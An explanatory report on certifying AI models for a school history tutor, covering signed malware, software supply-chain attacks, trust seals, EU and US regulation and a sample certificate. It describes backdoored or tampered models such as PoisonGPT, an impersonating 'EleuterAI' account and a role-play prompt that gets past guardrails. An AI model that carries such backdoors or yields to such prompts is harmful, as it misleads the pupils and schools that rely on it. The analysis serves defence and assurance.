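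*Certified Malware* (Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, 2017) examined 153,853 signed Windows files and identified 325 as malware. Of these, 189 had correct signatures, made with 111 different certificates. The researchers concentrated on suspicious files, so these numbers don't show how common signed malware is. They are more useful as evidence of how criminals obtain certificates.

| How the malware came to have the signature | Certificates |
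|---|---|
| Someone probably stole the publisher's key | 72 |
| An infected developer's computer signed it | 3 |
| Someone obtained a certificate in another company's name | 22 |
| Someone obtained a certificate through a shell company | 5 |
| Unknown | 9 |

In most of these cases, the signature identified an honest company that had lost control of its key. Eight of those companies confirmed the theft to the researchers, and five of the eight hadn't known about it. The certificate authorities had revoked only 27 of the 111 certificates.

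Even invalid signatures can help malware avoid detection. When Kim and colleagues copied old signatures from legitimate programs onto known ransomware, 34 antivirus products missed at least one sample they had caught before. A proper check would have shown that the signatures didn't match the files. A "Signed" badge on a model could mislead in the same way if the software that loads the model looks for a signature without verifying it.

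The problem has grown since. In *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found malware signed with 11,797 certificates from publicly trusted authorities. The authorities had revoked 17.56% of these certificates, a smaller share than in 2017. Part of the reason is that an authority may no longer be able to revoke a certificate once the authority's own signing certificate has expired, which applied to 3,789 of the certificates. A signature with a trusted timestamp, however, stays valid after the certificate expires. About 91,000 of the malware samples still passed Windows's check when the researchers tested them.

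The best-known case is SolarWinds, whose software many American government agencies used to monitor their networks. *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, an alert from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, describes how attackers inserted a malicious file into the company's development process before the company signed it with its genuine certificate. SolarWinds told regulators that the attackers could have used its products to break into as many as 18,000 customers, according to Fortune (2020). It later wrote that they had targeted significantly fewer. The American government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. Investigators needed other evidence to trace the attack, because the signature identified only SolarWinds.

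A more recent attack also got past provenance checks. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of programming tools from TanStack, an open-source project. They had inserted code into the project's automated release process and taken a login token from the computer's memory, which let them sign through Sigstore. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains that the signed records correctly named TanStack's repository and release process, so a user who checked for the expected builder would have accepted the files. The attack then spread to more than 170 packages, including some under the AI company Mistral's name. The packages contained software rather than model weights, but a developer that releases models through a similar automated process could have the same weakness.

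SLSA rejects press reports that these packages met its third level of build security. That level requires the build system to prevent jobs from interfering with each other or accessing signing credentials, which would have blocked this attack. The correction is fair, and it gives model publishers a good reason to aim for that level.

Tampered models are likely to be harder to catch than signed malware, because dozens of companies look for malware and, unlike a planted falsehood, it has to do something on the victim's computer. Even so, the signed malware that Zhao and colleagues studied first appeared in a widely used scanning service about 51 days after signing, on average.

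### When a signature deters a publisher

The best defense of certification is that a signature makes a named publisher answerable for a false claim without anyone having to prove intent. Suppose the supplier signs a statement that the tutor names Armstrong in answer to 50 listed questions about the moon landing. If the school asks the same questions and gets Gagarin, the claim is false, whether the supplier lied or was careless. The school can end the contract, demand its money back and warn other schools. CoSAI also expects this accountability to help careful publishers gain more trust and a larger share of the market.

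Whether this deters a dishonest publisher depends on a simple comparison. Let G be what the publisher gains from the false claim, L what it loses if caught, and p the chance that someone discovers the falsehood and traces it to the publisher. A publisher that cares only about money will be deterred if:

p × L > G

A signature makes it easier to trace a false claim to its publisher, but it doesn't make it easier to discover that the claim is false. If a publisher gains 1 million dollars by lying and has a 5% chance of being caught, lying is unprofitable on average only if the publisher would lose more than 20 million dollars when caught. A large company with many customers might lose that much. But for a well-hidden backdoor, the chance of being caught could be so low that even a large company would profit from lying on average.

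The publisher must also have made a claim that someone can disprove. If it signs only the hash of a biased model, it has made no false claim. A publisher accused of playing down a massacre can reply that historians disagree. It can also say that a thief signed the model, and this excuse is often plausible, since most of the certificates in Kim and colleagues' study were probably stolen. The excuse is less plausible if the signature was in a public log and the publisher had months to notice it but never objected.

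Some evidence suggests that criminals dislike signing malware in their own names. Kim and colleagues assume that malware authors avoid legitimate certificates because these would reveal their identities. Their study can't confirm this, since it looked specifically for stolen and fraudulent certificates. The prices that criminals pay are better evidence. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes a group that signed other criminals' malware for thousands of dollars per customer. Anyone willing to apply openly can pay much less. Zhao and colleagues give a price of 539 dollars for a one-year certificate from a leading authority. Fox Tempest's customers presumably paid in large part for anonymity, though some may have paid for convenience.

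Publishers of adware, which shows unwanted advertisements, by contrast typically sign with certificates issued legitimately to them, according to Kim and colleagues. Their products annoy people but are often legal, so they have less to fear from being identified. A publisher that slants a history model is probably more like an adware company than a ransomware gang. It can publicly defend its product as a matter of opinion, so being named would not deter it much.

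A signature doesn't hold signers accountable if they can discard the name they signed under. The group Fox Tempest created over a thousand certificates through Microsoft's own signing service, very likely with stolen American and Canadian identities. If so, the people named had made no false claim to answer for. Each certificate was valid for only 72 hours, but a short lifetime doesn't stop someone who can keep obtaining new ones. Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) reports that the group kept adapting as the company disabled its accounts and revoked its certificates. In May 2026, Microsoft seized Fox Tempest's infrastructure and sued the group. Security Affairs' *Microsoft dismantled malware-signing network Fox Tempest* describes the lawsuit as useful mainly as grounds for taking over domains and servers.

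For such a signer, L is little more than the price of a new identity. Zhao and colleagues describe a case in which the certificate authority Sectigo revoked an abuser's first two certificates after the malware was discovered. The abuser then obtained 16 more from Sectigo under fake identities. Other abusers changed a company's name slightly, for instance by replacing a capital "I" with a small "l", so that the new name looked the same as the revoked one. Creating Mithril's "EleuterAI" account took even less effort.

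A school can partly protect itself by accepting models only from publishers that have signed under the same name for years. These publishers have something to lose, but the rule also shuts out honest newcomers, and a long record doesn't rule out misuse. Zhao and colleagues found a certificate from 2016 that somebody had used to sign more than 60 harmless programs before it appeared on malware, including a program linked to a known espionage group. The signatures look the same whether the owner spent that time building a reputation or a thief took the key from an honest company.

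## Issuing a certificate and getting people to act on it

A publisher's own signature is weak evidence about its model when the publisher may be dishonest, so the school would rather have a certificate from someone who gains nothing from selling the tutor. An outside issuer has to make several decisions before testing, and these can matter as much as the tests.

### Who may certify and who pays

Under CoSAI's scheme, any organisation, including a hub, can examine a model and add its own signed claim alongside the publisher's, without needing anyone's permission. This suits specialists such as a history teachers' association, which could certify that a tutor gets the syllabus right without knowing how to scan for backdoors. But the school then has to judge certifiers instead of models, and it probably isn't much better at that. If a government licenses certifiers, the school has a short list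 to choose from, though small certifiers may not be able to afford the licence.

Someone also has to pay for the audit. If the supplier pays, the certifier risks losing a customer each time it refuses a certificate. If schools pay, the certifier works for the people who rely on the result. But once the result is published, every school can use it for free, so each has a reason to let the others pay. Split among 500 schools, a $50,000 audit would cost each one only $100, but someone would have to get them all to agree. A government could pay instead, which would be fine for checking most of the syllabus, but not for checking what the model says about a massacre that the government denies.

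Whoever pays often decides what the certifier may see. For the tutor, a certifier should have the weights, the system prompt, the lesson texts the supplier used for fine-tuning, and a genuine GPT-J for comparison. It also needs some access to the server, because otherwise it might test a different model from the one that answers the pupils.

### Evidence from website trust seals

Website owners have paid for certificates of good conduct since the 1990s, so there is some evidence on what happens when applicants pay. TRUSTe, an American organisation, let websites display its seal if they met its privacy rules. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) found that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it.

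To measure trustworthiness, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its programs gave a fresh email address to each sign-up form and counted the junk mail that followed. They also used a separate virtual computer to install any software a site offered and check for spyware. Edelman compared the results for about half a million popular sites with the membership lists of TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, a rival scheme with stricter rules.

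| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal is a good sign only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

For TRUSTe, the left side was about 0.17% and the right side about 0.38%. A visitor who knew these figures would have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

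A seal that is easy to get attracts applicants who have something to hide, a problem economists call adverse selection. The seal itself may not have made any site worse. One member, Direct Revenue, made advertising software that got onto people's computers without their consent and disguised itself as a printer driver to avoid removal. The same could happen with model certificates. EleutherAI gives GPT-J away and would gain little from a seal, but an account impersonating it under the name "EleuterAI" would gain a lot.

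TRUSTe had little financial reason to be strict, because it charged the sites it certified up to 7,999 dollars a year. It relied largely on the sites' own descriptions of what they did, and it revoked only two certificates in its first ten years. After January 2003 it received 3,416 complaints and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything.

The comparison calls for caution because Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board and because SiteAdvisor tested for things TRUSTe had never promised. The rules for TRUSTe's privacy seal didn't restrict spyware or the amount of email, so the study is better evidence that users read too much into the seal than that TRUSTe broke its own rules. The result still held after Edelman controlled for each site's traffic and type. It also held, less strongly, among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail the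 tests.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of Edelman's study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both statements could be true without contradicting Edelman, because a certifier can turn away 12% of applicants and still have worse members than average if enough bad sites apply.

Edelman suggests that if users learn slowly, it can take years for them to realize that such a seal is worthless and for sites then to stop paying for it, because the seal's first members give it a good name that later members can exploit. He estimates that none of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. He had no record of how the sites behaved in earlier years, so he assumed that they had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them.

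### Whether stricter certifiers do better

Defenders of certification can reply that TRUSTe was lax and that strict certifiers avoid the problem. BBBOnLine's record gives this some support. It required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and meet about three dozen privacy rules. Only three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy. If its members had been no better than other sites, the expected number would have been about seven, and the chance of three or fewer about 7%. Edelman's own analysis also finds that the difference is not statistically significant.

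BBBOnLine's greater problem was that it certified too few websites. It had issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applicants, and later closed the privacy scheme to new applicants. The same organisation ran a looser seal with about 50,000 members, and Edelman found those members somewhat less trustworthy. A certifier that examined models as carefully as BBBOnLine examined websites would cover very little of a hub with more than 3 million models.

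There is better evidence that independence matters from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to have their pollution measured by an auditor they chose and paid themselves. In an experiment reported in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues took a random group of factories, assigned them auditors at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories responded by polluting less.

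Suppliers of school tutors could likewise pay into a fund that picks the certifier. But repeat tests would expose fewer careless certifiers, because it is much harder to find a hidden behaviour twice than to measure a chimney twice. If a second auditor also finds no backdoor, the first may still have done a poor job.

Edelman also suggests that regulators could publish complaints about certified sites and make certifiers liable for negligent mistakes. A certifier that is paid only when it approves a site has a reason to approve bad ones if it loses nothing by doing so. CoSAI claims that signing makes publishers "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures", which can't be right in general. Although a signature can show that a publisher didn't release an altered model, it can also show that the publisher released a faulty one.

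Certifiers also have to think about how people read a short label. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found in 2024 that people rated headlines as less accurate when they were labeled as AI-generated, even if the headlines were true or a person had written them. This was largely because readers assumed that AI had written the headlines entirely, which the label didn't say. A parent who sees "certified" on a history tutor could similarly assume that somebody has checked the history it teaches, when the certifier may only have checked a hash. Once users doubt a seal, they may also distrust the honest companies that display it.

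### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for AI systems and for some models. A system is the whole product, which for the tutor means the weights, the system prompt and the supplier's software. The Act bans a few uses and sets its strictest requirements for those it classes as high-risk. A tutor is probably high-risk if it marks pupils' work or uses the marks to decide what they study next, but probably not if it only answers their questions.

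Before selling a high-risk system, its provider (the company that markets it under its own name) must complete a conformity assessment. For educational uses, the provider does this itself:

1. It sets up a quality management system, which covers how it designs, tests and monitors its products.
2. It writes technical documentation on the system's design, data and test results.
3. It checks both against the Act's requirements. These include a suitable level of accuracy and, where appropriate, measures against poisoned training data and tampered pre-trained models.
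4. It signs a declaration that the system complies, adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database.

Nobody outside the company has to test the tutor before it goes on sale. For some biometric systems, and for AI in products such as many medical devices, an outside organisation called a notified body examines the system or its documentation. Its certificates last at most four or five years, depending on the kind of system, and it can suspend or withdraw them.

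The provider's documentation must identify the version of the system and include signed and dated test reports, which is fairly close to evidence about a particular set of weights. But the Act doesn't require a hash, so a supplier could swap the weights and keep the same version number without the declaration revealing the change.

These rules don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus regulation moved the start date for listed high-risk uses, including those in education, to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's guide *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The date for AI in regulated products is now 2 August 2028. The dates moved partly because the technical standards weren't ready. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published just one standard, on quality management. A provider that follows these standards is legally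 presumed to meet the matching requirements. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real, because they delay the excessive demands on high-risk systems without easing them.

The Act also requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Whoever makes the change takes on the provider's duties. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, notes that a deployer also takes on these duties if it puts its own brand on a third party's system or repurposes it for a high-risk use. If a school's technician fine-tunes an essay-marking tutor on local lesson texts and this affects its accuracy, the school may become the provider.

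The Commission uses a cruder test for general-purpose models. Under its guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies such a model normally becomes its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. An edit like Mithril's takes almost no computing power. The Commission wrote this rule to decide who has to do the paperwork, and using it to decide whether an old certificate still applies would be a mistake.

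### ISO/IEC 42001

A supplier that wants to reassure a school may point to a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. The standard sets requirements for a company's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews for AI. A separate certification body, not ISO, issues the certificate after reading the company's documents, interviewing staff and inspecting a sample of records. The certificate usually lasts three years, with a check every year.

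The certificate covers a stated part of the company, not a model. A supplier could follow all its procedures, pass every inspection and still serve PoisonGPT to pupils without knowing it. Good procedures make this less likely, because they could require somebody to verify signatures before a model goes into use. To find out whether they do, the school can ask for the supplier's statement of applicability, which lists the controls the company has adopted, and ask how the supplier checks model files.

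### Proposals in the United States

Congress is considering rules for developers of the most advanced models. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. The act would require model cards, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the developer's size. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had yet reached the House floor.

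Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence. They would periodically evaluate a lab and its most advanced models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

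The draft would let labs pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. That condition would stop an evaluator from charging extra for a pass, but a lab could still hire a more lenient evaluator next time. In this respect the draft is closer to the old system in Gujarat than to the reformed one.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is today to prevent a dangerous release. Anthropic told Politico that the draft contained sensible policies it had advocated since June. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said it would revise the draft after safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

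A third proposal is to judge models by where they come from. On 20 November, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the report's 12 recommendations, including a standard for where companies get their models, an AI bill of materials, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The recommendations are not yet law.

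The chairs have a reasonable argument for judging models by origin. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found in their report that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. If tests can't find a hidden fault, a buyer has to judge the model by who made it. But a ban based on origin wouldn't require any evidence about what a particular set of weights does. It would allow PoisonGPT, because it descends from EleutherAI's model, and exclude a harmless Chinese model.

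The bar would also be hard to enforce. The committees warn that anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. A contractor's bill of materials would help only if the contractor knew the model's origin and reported it honestly. Tests for whether one model descends from another could catch some false statements, but the most accurate tests require access to the weights.

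| Scheme | Who examines | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 | Evidence about particular weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Usually the provider | A system for a stated use | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | Signed test reports for a version, but no hash |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification body | A company's procedures | In use | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent auditors | Large developers and advanced models | Introduced in July | Audits and model cards, with no reported link to a hash |
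| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators | Labs and their advanced models | Draft, under revision | Evaluations for catastrophic risks, with no reported link to a hash |
| House chairs' bar | Federal agencies and contractors | Models developed in China | Recommendation | None, because origin decides |

None of these would give the school a certificate that identifies the tutor's weights by hash. The American bills are about catastrophes, so neither would cover a small company's history tutor. For now, the school would have to get the certificate through a private agreement with the supplier and a certifier.

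### Why claims about behaviour get out of date

A claim that a model resists misuse becomes less reliable over time, even if the weights, and therefore the file's hash, stay the same. People keep finding new prompts that get models to ignore their guardrails, the rules and filters meant to stop harmful output. For example, the tutor might have a guardrail against denying historical massacres, and a pupil might get past it by asking for a speech for a character in a play.

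*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) offers a mathematical proof that developers can't solve this problem permanently. It builds on the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that there are limits to what one can prove from a finite set of rules. Adding a rule to close one gap leaves another. According to NIST, the American standards agency where Vassilev works, the same logic applies to guardrails, so some prompt will get past them however many a developer adds.

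The proof doesn't show how to find such a prompt or how long the search would take. It also applies only if the system accepts and produces free-form text. A tutor that could only choose from 500 answers written by teachers might choose the wrong one, but no prompt could make it give an answer outside that list. For an ordinary chatbot, though, a certifier can truthfully state only that the guardrails withstood the prompts it had tried by a certain date, not that they withstand every prompt.

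That date matters, because attackers continue looking after the certifier has stopped. Suppose that somebody finds a new way past the guardrails of such tutors once a year on average, at random times. The chance that nobody has found one t months after the test is:

e^(−t/12)

The chance that the claim still holds is 78% after three months, 61% after six and 37% after a year. These figures assume an invented rate of successful attacks. A certifier would have to estimate the real rate from how often attacks on similar systems have succeeded. At the invented rate, it would have to test again about every three months to keep the chance at 75% or higher.

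Other claims last longer. The tutor's accuracy on a given history syllabus changes only if somebody alters the tutor, though the syllabus may be revised. It therefore makes sense to give each claim its own expiry date.

Vassilev recommends that developers constantly search for new attacks, update their guardrails when they find one, and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make attacks require more resources than attackers have. This is good advice, but every update changes the system that certifiers tested. A supplier could therefore lose its certificate by fixing a weakness quickly, even though a supplier that ignored the weakness could keep its own. The EU Act's treatment of planned changes suggests that the certificate could list in advance which updates the supplier may make and which tests it must repeat afterwards.

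### Changes, copies and withdrawal

All other changes to the tutor should void the certificate, including quantizing the weights, which can bring out a hidden fault. A test of one model is weak evidence about others in its family, so a certificate shouldn't cover a whole family at once, even though that would be cheaper. GPT-J and PoisonGPT, for example, are in the same family. In CoSAI's scheme, whoever modifies a model can add a new signature that extends the record of its history, so a buyer can at least see which version the certifier tested.

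If the certifier later finds a fault, it can't recall the model. The files stay on the supplier's server, and the old signature remains mathematically valid. The certifier can only announce that it has withdrawn the certificate, for example by adding the model's hash to a public list, and rely on people to check it.

Web browsers have had this problem for years. Many accept a website's certificate if they can't reach the service that lists withdrawn ones, so an attacker who blocks the service can keep using a withdrawn certificate. Browser makers and certificate authorities have therefore agreed to cut the maximum life of these certificates in stages, from 398 days to 47 by 2029. A short life limits the damage even when nobody checks the list, if the software refuses expired certificates.

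The tutor's server could combine the two methods by checking the list every day and shutting the tutor down if the list is unreachable for a week. A shorter limit would give better protection but would also cut off lessons whenever the certifier's website had a fault.

Copies are harder to deal with, because withdrawing the hash of one file doesn't affect quantized or fine-tuned versions of it. The certifier could warn the makers of these versions, but only those who kept a good record of each model's history. The House committees point out that a model's descendants are far harder to trace than physical equipment and can take months to replace. A school should therefore agree with its supplier beforehand on what will replace the tutor if the certifier withdraws the certificate in the middle of term.

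The certifier should also say why it is withdrawing a certificate. If somebody stole the certifier's signing key, the tutor may be fine and need only a new certificate. But if the tutor is denying a massacre, the school should switch it off that day.

### What certification costs small developers

*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) cites the European Commission's estimate that compliance will add between 23,850 and 40,400 euros to the cost of certain high-risk systems. At the upper figure, a supplier to 200 schools would have to recover about 200 euros from each, while a supplier to four schools would have to recover about 10,000 euros from each and would probably give up.

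Whether the schools get their money's worth depends on what the certifier looks for. In the earlier example of Microsoft's backdoor scanner, which used invented figures, a clean result lowered the chance that a model had been altered from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,000, a reduction of 0.0875 percentage points. If 200 schools split a cost of 40,400 euros, each would pay 202 euros for this reduction, which would be worthwhile only if an altered tutor would cost the school more than about 230,000 euros. That loss seems high for a history tutor, though not for a model that helps a hospital choose treatments. A test of ordinary accuracy is much better value, because ordinary mistakes are so common that the school will certainly run into them.

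Assessment costs affect volunteers differently from suppliers. If each model needed an assessment at the Commission's lower figure, somebody who releases twenty fine-tuned versions of GPT-J for free would have to pay at least 477,000 euros, and would presumably stop releasing them. The EU Act mostly avoids this by putting the high-risk duties on the company that markets the finished system. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* reports that the Digital Omnibus also simplified obligations for smaller organisations. The FRONTIER Act spares small developers too, by putting its heaviest duties on the largest ones.

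A rule that exempts small developers also exempts most of the people who might tamper with a model, because most altered models come from small accounts. But a rule without exemptions would remove many useful models, and a dishonest publisher could still move its files elsewhere. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, urged Congress in early December to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing that lower AI costs benefit companies in every sector (Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). The group's members have an interest in cheap models, but schools also benefit from them.

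It is probably fairest to ask very little of the volunteer and much more of the supplier. Hubs can sign uploads automatically, with almost no effort from the volunteer. The supplier knows what the tutor is for, earns money from it and is the only one who can give a certifier access to the finished system.

### A certificate for the school's tutor

The certificate below follows these recommendations. All its figures are invented, and the error rate matches the one assumed earlier for a tutor built on GPT-J.

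| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Subject | The files of History Tutor 1.0, which the attached manifest lists by SHA-256 hash, with the attached system prompt, answer filter and server settings |
| Certifier | A testing company that a fund for school software chose at random. The supplier paid the fund a fixed fee before testing began |
| Access | We had the weights, the lesson texts and the supplier's server. We did not search GPT-J's original training data |
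| Origin | The supplier states that it fine-tuned EleutherAI's GPT-J-6B on 2,000 lesson texts. We confirmed that its starting files match EleutherAI's signed manifest. We did not observe the fine-tuning |
| Accuracy | We asked 3,000 questions drawn at random from the school's history syllabus, and two history teachers marked the answers. The tutor got 612 wrong, or 20.4% (95% confidence interval: 19.0% to 21.8%). We cannot tell whether anyone planted any of these errors |
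| Backdoors | The scanner named in the annex found no short phrase that makes the tutor give a fixed response. It can miss other kinds of backdoor, and the annex gives its detection rate |
| Guardrails | Two testers spent 40 hours trying to get the tutor to deny ten listed events. They succeeded with four. The supplier has the prompts |
| Expiry | Issued on 1 December 2026. The guardrail result expires on 1 March 2027 and everything else on 31 July 2027 |
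| Permitted changes | The supplier may add rules to the answer filter if it repeats the 200 questions in the annex and publishes the result. Any other change to the subject, including quantizing the weights, voids this certificate |
| Withdrawal | We publish withdrawn hashes, with reasons, in a public list. The supplier's server checks the list daily and stops the tutor after seven days without an answer |
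| Exclusions | Questions outside the syllabus, answers that mislead by leaving something out, other copies of the tutor, and the intentions of the supplier or anyone else who worked on the model |

A school that reads the accuracy line will probably let pupils use this tutor only with a teacher present. It may also ask the supplier to rebuild the tutor from a newer model, which would need a new certificate.
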